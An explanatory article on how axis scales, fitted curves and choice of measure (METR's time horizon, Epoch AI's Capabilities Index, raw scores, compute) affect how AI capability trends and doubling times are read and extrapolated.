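# Axis scaling and extrapolation of AI capability trend lines

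## What an AI capability trend line is made of

An AI capability trend line is a straight line or curve fitted to measurements of successive AI systems. Most charts put release dates on the horizontal axis and a measure of ability on the vertical axis, though some use computing power or cost instead of dates. Researchers, companies and governments use these charts to judge how fast AI is improving, and many extend the line past the last measurement to forecast what later systems will do. The best-known chart comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits it with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development.

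People usually look at an AI capability trend line to learn whether the pace of progress is steady or changing. The answer depends partly on the AI systems and partly on four choices made by whoever drew the chart: the quantity plotted, the scale of each axis, the type of curve, and the range of data it is fitted to.

### Five numbers drawn several ways

Suppose that the best AI system of each year takes the same test, and that the scores over five years are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 8 to 16 is eight times as tall as the step from 1 to 2, and the points curve upwards. On a logarithmic (log) axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. Both of those steps are doublings, so they have the same height, and all five points lie on a straight line. The line would bend only if the growth rate changed, which is why epidemiologists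 like log axes. A log axis makes absolute differences harder to see, though, because the last step, a gain of 8 points, looks no bigger than the first, a gain of 1.

The horizontal axis can also be linear or log. Dates nearly always go on a linear axis, while computing power usually goes on a log axis because it varies by many factors of ten between systems.

Changing the quantity plotted can straighten an exponential curve, just as a logarithmic axis does. If something doubles every year, the number of doublings since year 0 runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which makes a straight line on a linear axis. One of the two main measures of AI capability behaves much like a count of doublings.

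Then comes the curve. Four families cover most of the published charts. In the table, *y* is the plotted quantity and *t* is time.

| Curve | Equation | On a linear axis | On a log axis | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Straight | Rises, but ever less steeply | Lengthens |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(rt) | Bends upwards | Straight | Constant |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | S-shaped, levelling off at L | Almost straight at first, then flattens towards L | Lengthens; no doubling is left once y passes L/2 |
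| Hyperbola | y = A / (T − t) | Bends upwards, vertical at t = T | Still bends upwards, vertical at t = T | Halves with every doubling |

In the first two rows, *a* is the value at time zero, *b* is the amount gained per unit of time and *r* is the growth rate. For the logistic curve, *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the steepness and *t₀* is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and starts to flatten. For the hyperbola, *T* is the date at which the curve reaches infinity and *A* sets its height. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential, meaning that its doubling time shrinks.

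The five numbers follow an exponential exactly, and the exponential gives 32 for year 5. A straight line fitted by least squares to all five points gives only 17. Fitted to the last three points, it gives 21, so the forecast depends on which points are fitted as well as on the type of curve. A logistic curve is harder to rule out, because one with a ceiling of 64 can pass through the first and last points and miss the other three by at most about 0.6. It gives 27 for year 5, close to the exponential's 32, but for year 10 it gives 62 where the exponential gives 1,024. Five noise-free points are enough to rule out a hyperbola through the same two end points, because it gives 3.4 for year 3, when the actual value is 8. That hyperbola would reach infinity a few months after the last measurement.

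### Doubling time

The number people quote from an exponential trend is its doubling time, and it comes straight from the slope on a log axis. Taking the natural logarithm of the exponential equation gives

ln y = ln a + rt,

which is a straight line with slope *r*. The quantity has doubled after a time *d* for which e^(rd) = 2, so

d = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r.

In base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per unit of time, and the doubling time is 1 divided by the slope.

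A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of 7 months for its main measure, with a possible acceleration to 4 months in 2024. A 7-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and a 4-month doubling time means 8 times a year. The difference compounds, so over two years the quantity grows about 11-fold at the first rate and 64-fold at the second.

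### How people read log charts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, newspapers printed the same curves on both linear and logarithmic axes, and several research groups tested how readers understood them. Their results seem at first to conflict.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, randomly assigned 2,074 US residents to see the country's COVID-19 death toll up to 18 April 2020 on either a linear or a log axis. When asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more, 84% of the linear group and 41% of the log group answered correctly, according to the researchers' summary for the London School of Economics, though the two groups were about equally confident. Their regression implies that 92% of the linear group and 10% of the log group correctly answered a similar question about an invented infection. Both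 groups forecast too many deaths for the following week. The average forecast was 63,429 with the linear chart and 71,250 with the log chart, and the actual figure was 54,256.

They also concluded that the axis changed people's policy preferences, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Before statistical adjustment, the two groups did not differ significantly in their support for closing non-essential businesses, preferred reopening date, willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to pay for masks. Differences appear only after adjusting for respondents' other answers, and they are inconsistent. For example, the linear group wanted businesses to stay shut 15 to 17 days longer but was less supportive of closing them in the first place. Some of the answers used in the adjustment, such as whether the respondent had read the graph correctly, were themselves affected by which axis the respondent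 saw, so adjusting for them can create a difference between the groups that the axis did not cause.

Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, ran a larger test of attitudes alone. They split 2,500 Canadians into three groups, who saw a linear chart of cases, a log chart or no chart. Support for the instruction to stay at home and the date by which people expected to return to work were essentially the same in all three groups. Perhaps no chart could have changed their views, since 54% of respondents gave the maximum score of 10 for support. Sevi and colleagues suggest that opinions had already hardened, or that people had already seen many charts of both kinds. They did not test whether people could read the charts, so their result does not challenge the comprehension gap. Their result on policy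 agrees with the unadjusted figures from the American experiment. By contrast, Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, found that log charts made laypeople see the disease as less dangerous and support intervention less.

Whether readers understand a linear or a log axis better depends largely on the task. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, gave 95 Lithuanian students charts of hypothetical outbreaks in three countries. On questions about what the chart showed, 86% to 95% answered correctly with a linear axis and 42% to 54% with a log axis. A typical mistake on the log axis was to read a point halfway between the gridlines for 100 and 1,000 as 500 instead of about 300. But when asked to predict which of two outbreaks a third would come to resemble, 96% were right with the log axis and 60% with the linear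 one. Computer science students did no better than language students until both had a short lesson.

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) also found that log axes improved predictions. Its 122 volunteers saw 20 days of a simulated epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. They underestimated most when the axis was linear and extended far above the data. The log axis gave clearly better estimates at the slower growth rates, but the volunteers, unlike newspaper readers, had been briefed on log scales beforehand.

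None of these experiments used AI charts, but readers of AI charts face the same two tasks. A log axis is useful for checking whether a growth rate has held, but poor for judging how much the latest model added.

### Which comparisons the numbers allow

A log axis makes sense only if ratios of the plotted quantity are meaningful, and for many quantities they are not. Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal differences represent equal amounts, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as from 20 to 30. But its zero is the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, which makes it a ratio scale, an interval scale with a true zero on which ratios are meaningful. In kelvins, the two temperatures are 293 and 283, a ratio of 1.04.

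Temperatures of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 degrees Celsius are 33.8, 35.6, 39.2, 46.4 and 60.8 degrees Fahrenheit. The Fahrenheit values don't double, but the gains between them (1.8, 3.6, 7.2 and 14.4) still do. Gains that grow on one scale therefore keep growing when the zero and unit change, so an interval scale is enough to show acceleration in that sense. A claim that something doubles every so many months, or that its doubling time has shortened, requires a ratio scale.

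Without at least an interval scale, even the first claim fails. If the numbers show only which system is better, any monotonic transformation, which keeps the order but can change the gaps, is as valid as the original. Base-2 logarithms turn the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 into 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is steady progress. Taking square roots of those logarithms gives 0, 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2, which is a slowdown. All three versions rank the five systems in the same order.

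### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, 50% unless another is given. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software engineering and machine-learning research. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the long ones is an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of each task; for the rest, METR's researchers estimated it. Each AI system then made about eight attempts at every task, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. METR fits this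 equation to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the system's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each AI system. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero, so the probability of success is σ(0), or 50%.

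OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. A factor of five corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86 with natural logarithms, and would give o3 an 80% horizon of 22 minutes. For an eight-hour task (480 minutes), the bracketed expression is then 0.86 × (ln 110 − ln 480) = −1.27, which gives o3 a 22% chance of success.

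METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and that AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. People often misread it as the time for which an AI can work alone. The chance of success at a 50% horizon also varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

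The trend line is fitted separately, after the horizons are estimated. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method doesn't force them to grow exponentially. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to log horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), which is growth of 3.4 times a year (2.9 to 4.6). The same method and tasks, applied only to models released in 2024, gave a doubling time of 143 days, or growth of 5.9 times a year.

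The log axis is almost unavoidable here. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. On a linear chart ten centimetres tall with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would be 0.03 millimetres above the bottom.

The position of any one model is much less certain than the slope of the line. METR (2026) puts the error on a single horizon at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. On a log axis, a factor of two covers the same distance at any height. Much of this error is shared by all the models, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every horizon at once, so it affects the slope less.

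### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's measure depends on one set of tasks with human timings. The research group Epoch AI took a different route, to make use of the many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) that already exist. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while: early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore joined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single scale, using 1,324 scores. They borrowed the approach from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty together from the results. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its equation is

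score = σ(α(C − D))

where *C* is the capability of the AI model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark and *α* is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability rises. The σ is the same logistic function as before. It serves here as the link function, the curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it.

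Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a discrimination of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty, so its expected score on ARC-AGI is σ(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a discrimination of 0.08, the same model's expected score is 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

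The equation uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every *α*. This makes the scale's zero and unit arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In the original paper, where zero was the difficulty of a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, GPT-5 scored 2.65. Because the zero is arbitrary, it would be a mistake to call GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or to put the ECI on a log axis.

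The ECI is therefore at best an interval scale, and Epoch AI treats it as one. According to its *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress.

The two measures turn out to be closely related. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that the scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On their original scale, with the horizon in minutes, the conversion is

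horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

GPT-4's score of 1.60 converts to a time horizon of 3.8 minutes, close to the 4 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian give. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly along a straight line. Multiplying by 3.69 gives a slope of 2.03 per year for the natural logarithm of the horizon, so the horizon doubles every 0.693/2.03 years, or about four months. Steady gains in the ECI therefore correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon, and a trend that is straight on a linear ECI axis is also straight on a log axis for the time horizon. Equal steps on either scale may not be equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

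## Choosing what to plot on the vertical axis

A chart of the ECI shows AI improving along a fairly straight line, while a chart of the time horizon in hours stays near zero for years and then rises steeply. Both can be accurate because the ECI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that the two charts show the same trend with the vertical axis transformed, and that neither axis measures how capable AI is.

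### Three models on four axes

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The gaps between releases were 113 and 109 days, close enough that the gains from one model to the next can stand in for rates of progress. In the table, the raw score is the share of METR's original 170 tasks that a model completed. The horizons are for the same tasks and come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The ECI scores come from Epoch AI. METR has published other horizons for o3, including the 110 minutes used earlier.

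| Vertical axis | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 66% | 70% | 75% | 4 points | 5 points |
| Log horizon (base 2, minutes) | 6.6 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 0.55 doublings | 1.07 doublings |
| Horizon | 94 min | 138 min | 289 min | 44 min | 151 min |
| ECI | 147.1 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 2.9 points | 0.0 points |

The pace of progress hardly changed when measured by raw score, but progress stopped when measured by the ECI. The second gain was more than three times the first in minutes and about twice the first on the log axis.

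The first three rows re-express results on the same tasks, so the differences between them come almost entirely from the axis. The ECI row also reflects different evidence, since the index draws on dozens of other benchmarks, on which Opus 4.5 did about as well as GPT-5. The 90% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 148.0 to 152.7, so it may be a little worse or a little better than GPT-5. Lewis's "one picture" therefore describes the overall trend in the charts over several years, and individual models can depart from it.

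### How the raw score becomes a time horizon

Across all of METR's data, Lewis finds that raw score and log horizon follow nearly the same trend, with the horizon doubling for about every 6 percentage points of raw score. The table gives a similar figure of 5.6 points per doubling between o3 and Opus 4.5, where raw score rose 9 points over 1.6 doublings.

The 6% is roughly what you would expect from the design of the task suite. METR's tasks take humans from about one second to a little under 30 hours, a range of about 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, and a model solved every task shorter than its horizon and none that was longer, each doubling of the horizon would add 1/16.7 of the tasks, or 6%. Real models' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, but the logistic curve is symmetrical, so the failures below the horizon roughly cancel the successes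 above it. The real tasks are not spread so evenly. The shortcut would give o3 a horizon of 35 minutes where METR gives 94, though it is more accurate for the ratios between models' horizons.

There is also a general statistical reason. When every test-taker attempts every item, the total number of correct answers contains nearly all the information about ability, and if every test-taker also has the same slope *β*, it contains all of it. METR uses this for benchmarks that publish only an overall score, assuming a slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length, the average on its own tasks, and finding the horizon that would produce the published score. The estimate can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

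The straight line in raw scores depends on METR's decision to cover many orders of magnitude in task length, so there is no more reason to treat it as the real shape of progress than the exponential curve in horizons. If METR had spread its tasks evenly by the minute between zero and 30 hours, going from a one-hour horizon to a two-hour one would have added about 3 points to the raw score, and going from 10 hours to 20 would have added 33. The raw score would then have curved upwards much as the horizon does, while the horizons themselves would in principle have stayed the same.

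### Why people take exponentially longer on harder tasks

Lewis's more interesting argument is about people. Suppose that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty:

time ~ 10^(difficulty − ability)

If tasks that get harder in equal steps took people 1 minute, 10 minutes, 100 minutes and so on, an AI system that improved at a steady pace would have a time horizon that grew exponentially. The exponential growth would come from how human completion times increase with difficulty, so the log of the horizon would be the better measure of the AI.

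Research on human testing gives this some support. Completion times tend to follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a log axis) in tests ranging from reaction tests to untimed online tests, and a common model treats higher ability as dividing the time by some factor. METR's timings look similar, in that different people's times on the same task differ by multiples. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. The same pattern would arise if a task at one level of complexity consisted of several tasks from the level below, as a shopping trip consists of a drive, a shop and another drive, because time would then multiply with each level.

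If this is right, a task's length depends on who does it. A task that takes one engineer two hours might take a better engineer one hour and a worse one four. But the doubling time would stay mostly the same. If METR had hired people who were half as fast on every task, every horizon would double, and the trend on a log axis would move up without changing slope.

### One version step larger than all earlier progress

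Lewis compares two neighbouring versions of Claude to show what goes wrong when people read the horizon as capability. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes by METR's corrected method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes) for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is 426 minutes longer. If every minute of horizon stood for the same amount of capability, this one version step would be a bigger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5.

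Relative to earlier progress, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks much larger in minutes than on the other axes. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. The horizon grew by 6.2 doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 and by 1.3 more to Opus 4.6, so the last step was about a fifth of the earlier gain. The ratio is about the same on the ECI, where GPT-4 scored 126.2, Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 and Opus 4.6 scored 155.0. In minutes, the last step was one and a half times the earlier gain.

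Lewis admits that the example may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was somewhat above trend and its horizon is very uncertain. With the 80% horizon, the same step is only about 40% of all earlier progress. But any exponential produces such comparisons, since the gain during the latest doubling equals everything gained before it. Measured in minutes, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the first version of the ECI, the ratio was about two, and even that surprised people, most of whom had been more impressed by GPT-4.

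The horizon also looks odd as a measure of people. If one engineer completes 70% of METR's tasks and another completes 50%, the first has about ten times the horizon of the second, at 6 percentage points per doubling of the horizon, but few employers would consider the first ten times as good an engineer.

### The case for plotting time

Lewis's own essay contains much of the reply. A minute is a real unit with a true zero, and an hour is twice as long as half an hour whatever the scale's designer assumed. Kwa and colleagues chose human time to express AI capabilities in terms of human ones. The ECI has no such anchor. People's intuitions are also poor evidence about scales. Eyes and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of light and sound intensity, and perhaps people sense ability in the same compressed way.

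The link between human time and AI success is an empirical finding by METR, and its strength varies with the type of task. Human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks. On video-understanding tasks, METR found the relationship too weak for a time horizon to mean much and left those tasks out of its main analysis. Nguyen and Fithian cite similar results for a broad range of paid work.

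Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long might plausibly be worth about twice as much. Lewis accepts that this argument helps a little. But it needs evidence that usefulness grows with the horizon, and the unit alone doesn't provide it.

These are good reasons to plot the horizon and to say that it has doubled, but they do not justify calling a model twice as capable. Task length has a true zero, but nobody knows what zero capability would be, or whether a model that can do one-hour tasks has half the ability of one that can do two-hour tasks.

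### What fixes the size of an ECI point

The ECI does not use human time, so its intervals come from its link function, the logistic curve. If four models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, the curve places them 0, 1, 2 and 3 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so they are equally spaced.

The logistic curve could be replaced with a clipped line, which rises straight from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. The gaps between the models would then be in the ratio 23:15:7, and the same scores would show a marked slowdown instead of steady progress.

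The data could in principle settle which curve is right, as happened in chess, where rating systems moved from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. But the two curves differ mainly near 0% and 100%, where AI benchmarks are least informative. Lewis points to a comparison in the original ECI paper by Ho and colleagues, in which the logistic curve had an R² of 0.8641 and the clipped line 0.8683, a difference too small to justify preferring either.

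The ECI is less sensitive to the choice of link function than the four-model example, because it combines many benchmarks. A model close to the ceiling on one test is usually in the middle of the range on another, where the choice matters less. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. Lewis regards the choice between link functions as a fairly minor problem, and shows this by replacing each model's ECI with its rank (first, second, third and so on), which discards the intervals. The ranks correlate with the ECI at about 0.97, and the chart looks much the same.

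That result supports the broad rise, which would appear under any reasonable link function, but it gives less support to the intervals. Ranks contain no information about the size of gaps, so a chart of ranks that resembles a chart of the ECI is poor evidence that the gaps are right. A correlation this high is also unremarkable, since a large set of numbers drawn from a normal distribution correlates with its own ranks at about 0.98.

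Ranks would make a terrible measure of progress because they depend on how often companies release models. Lewis imagines a company that has built a far better model. Releasing it in one go raises the top rank by one, but putting out a hundred small upgrades first raises the top rank by a hundred, so the chart shows a burst of progress that didn't happen.

Lewis's more serious objection would also apply to the clipped line. The ECI gives each benchmark its own difficulty and discrimination, but assumes that all benchmarks share the same shape of curve. With the logistic, a rise from 12% to 27% must represent as much new capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, whether the questions are about chess, science or code. Without a common shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, and any monotonic transformation of the index would fit equally well.

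People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. If scores on newer tests respond to ability differently, the index could climb steadily while progress was slowing down, or the reverse. Lewis suspects that something like this is behind the apparent acceleration of 2024. We can't rule out such a distortion from the scores, but that doesn't mean it is large, and most benchmarks do have roughly S-shaped curves.

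Equal intervals have a concrete meaning in one case, when every test-taker and every item has the same slope. One unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. This is the Rasch model, and METR's data come fairly close to it. METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting success against task length and checked how well each predicted results on held-out tasks. A logistic curve with one slope for all models did best. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any task by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

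That makes the log horizon usable as an interval scale, but only for success at METR's tasks. In Lewis's view, it measures the wrong thing well, because doing well on test questions is related to being good at the subject but is not the same.

### How human time converts into difficulty for AI

The shared-slope model still assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, which fall into 79 families of similar tasks. They took the shared slope as their baseline, since it beat METR's standard method on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy. It can be written as

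log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *α* is the ability of the AI system and *β* is the common slope. Their first new model replaces log₂ t with f(log₂ t). Here *f* is a monotone spline, a smooth curve joined together from cubic pieces that can bend freely but never turn downwards. All 26 systems share the same *f*, so it works as a conversion table from human time to difficulty for AI. METR had tried splines before, but with a separate one for each system, and those did not beat the shared slope.

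Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty. The task's length and family help predict that difficulty, but a task can be harder or easier than its length suggests. The model also accounts for the fact that repeated attempts by one system at one task tend to end the same way. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, all the attempts succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight tasks.

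Nguyen and Fithian compared the models using cross-validation. They divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group using models fitted to the other four. Because each family stayed within one group, a model could not do well just because it had been fitted to near-copies of the test tasks. They scored the predictions in four ways (two general measures of error, plus the accuracy of the 50% and 80% horizons) and weighted the tasks in three ways, for a total of 12 measures.

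Both new models did better than the shared slope on all 12. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For most individual systems the difference was too uncertain to rely on, and for the strongest ones the methods give nearly the same results.

The improvement comes from a bend in *f*. The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Within this range, a slight improvement in a system can therefore multiply its horizon while barely changing its chances on any given task. In the second model, systems with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have much closer chances of success, on tasks of every length, than systems the same distance apart elsewhere on the chart. Correcting for the bend moves some of the horizons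 outside METR's original 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian then plotted ability, using the values of *α* from their second model, rescaled linearly to match the logs of METR's horizons. The result was almost identical to METR's chart, with an R² of 0.996, and closer to it than the horizons from their own model were. Their model converts ability to a horizon by finding the difficulty at which the system has an even chance of success, then using the inverse of *f* to convert that difficulty into minutes. METR's method treats *f* as a straight line, so its conversion into minutes leaves out the bend. But both methods arrive at nearly the same abilities, because ability depends on results across all the tasks and the flat stretch covers only some of them.

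METR's chart may therefore show ability at software tasks, measured in odds of success, even though its vertical axis is labeled in minutes. This fits Lewis's view that the log horizon is a kind of test score. It also supports using the log axis, because equal vertical distances on the chart would correspond closely to equal changes in the odds, even where the minutes are misleading.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again if METR adds tasks longer than 30 hours, and that a method assuming a straight line would not show the change. They also assume that the tasks represent real work, that a single number can describe ability, and that the human times are sound.

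### How a few tasks can move a horizon

During 2025, the longest published horizon rose from about one hour to almost five. METR's suite at the time had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. That range spans two doublings, which leaves seven tasks per doubling. By the shortcut used earlier, each additional task solved lengthened the horizon by about 10%.

Critics of the METR plot pointed out that this makes the horizon easy to game. The task subjects were public, and most tasks in this range were hacking contests and machine-learning exercises. A company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, and might do so unintentionally, since it wants to sell models that are good at coding and machine learning.

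Failures in one range of task lengths can also lower a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which had only six tasks, most of them hacking contests.

About 15% of METR's task suite is public, including all five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of this drop to RE-Bench. Scores on four of its tasks rose between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100%.

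Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the problems. Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation problems in general, so the scores may well reflect real ability. But a handful of tasks account for nearly five hours of its time horizon. Without those tasks, the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 falls from one and a half times all earlier progress to about half of all earlier progress.

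Results on very short tasks also affect the estimated horizons. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there force a shallow slope. Removing those failures lets the curve drop more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon, however, nearly doubled to over two hours.

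The slope can even determine which model ranks higher. METR's announcement *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reported the longest 50% horizon METR had published so far. But Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a 50% horizon of under three hours.

Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR cannot rule out that no correction is needed.

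To try to fix the shortage of tasks, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had human completion times for only 5 of those 31. With the new suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As a result, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. With the earliest models included, the doubling time stayed at 196 days.

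The new tasks soon became too easy for stronger models too, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A member of METR, replying to a critical post titled *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, called the shortage of long tasks a "real problem".

The criticism applies most strongly to conclusions drawn from the latest point on the chart, and much less to the long trend. The increase from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6's twelve hours is more than 14 doublings, and an error of a factor of two would change that count by only one.

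### What each axis permits

*On Measurement Scales* describes the standard way of classifying scales, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced in 1946. It classifies scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. The table applies this method to the four axes.

| Vertical axis | What it permits | What it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score on METR's tasks | "The new model completed 5 percentage points more of these tasks" | "Progress was steady", since a different mix of task lengths would bend the line |
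| Time horizon in minutes | "The horizon doubled" | "The model is twice as capable" |
| Log time horizon | "The horizon's growth rate has changed" | "Every doubling was an equal gain", above all between 2 and 30 minutes |
| ECI | "The new model does better across benchmarks", and comparisons of gaps if all benchmarks share the logistic shape | "The model is 5% more capable", or any other ratio |

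People can often do a little more than rank models by capability, because some gaps are plainly bigger than others, as Lewis accepts. The gap from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is about five times the gap from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on both the log horizon and the ECI, and only a very strange rescaling would reverse that. Plotting the horizon in minutes does reverse it, which is a reason not to treat minutes as a measure of capability. Claims that progress has sped up usually compare gaps much closer in size, such as one year's gain and the next, so a modest change of axis can change which gap is larger.

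## Choosing what to plot on the horizontal axis: dates, compute or cost

A chart with dates on the horizontal axis shows the pace of progress but not the resources used to achieve it. To show these, researchers replace the dates with computing power ("compute") or money. They measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and almost always plot it on a log axis. This convention comes from experiments on language models in the early 2020s.

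### Scaling laws

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. At each point in a text it has not seen, the model gives some probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, plotted loss against the size of the model, the amount of training text and the compute. Each time the loss followed a power law. For compute *C* the law is

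L = kC^(−α)

where *k* is a constant and *α* sets how fast the loss falls. Taking logarithms gives ln L = ln k − α ln C, which is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic.

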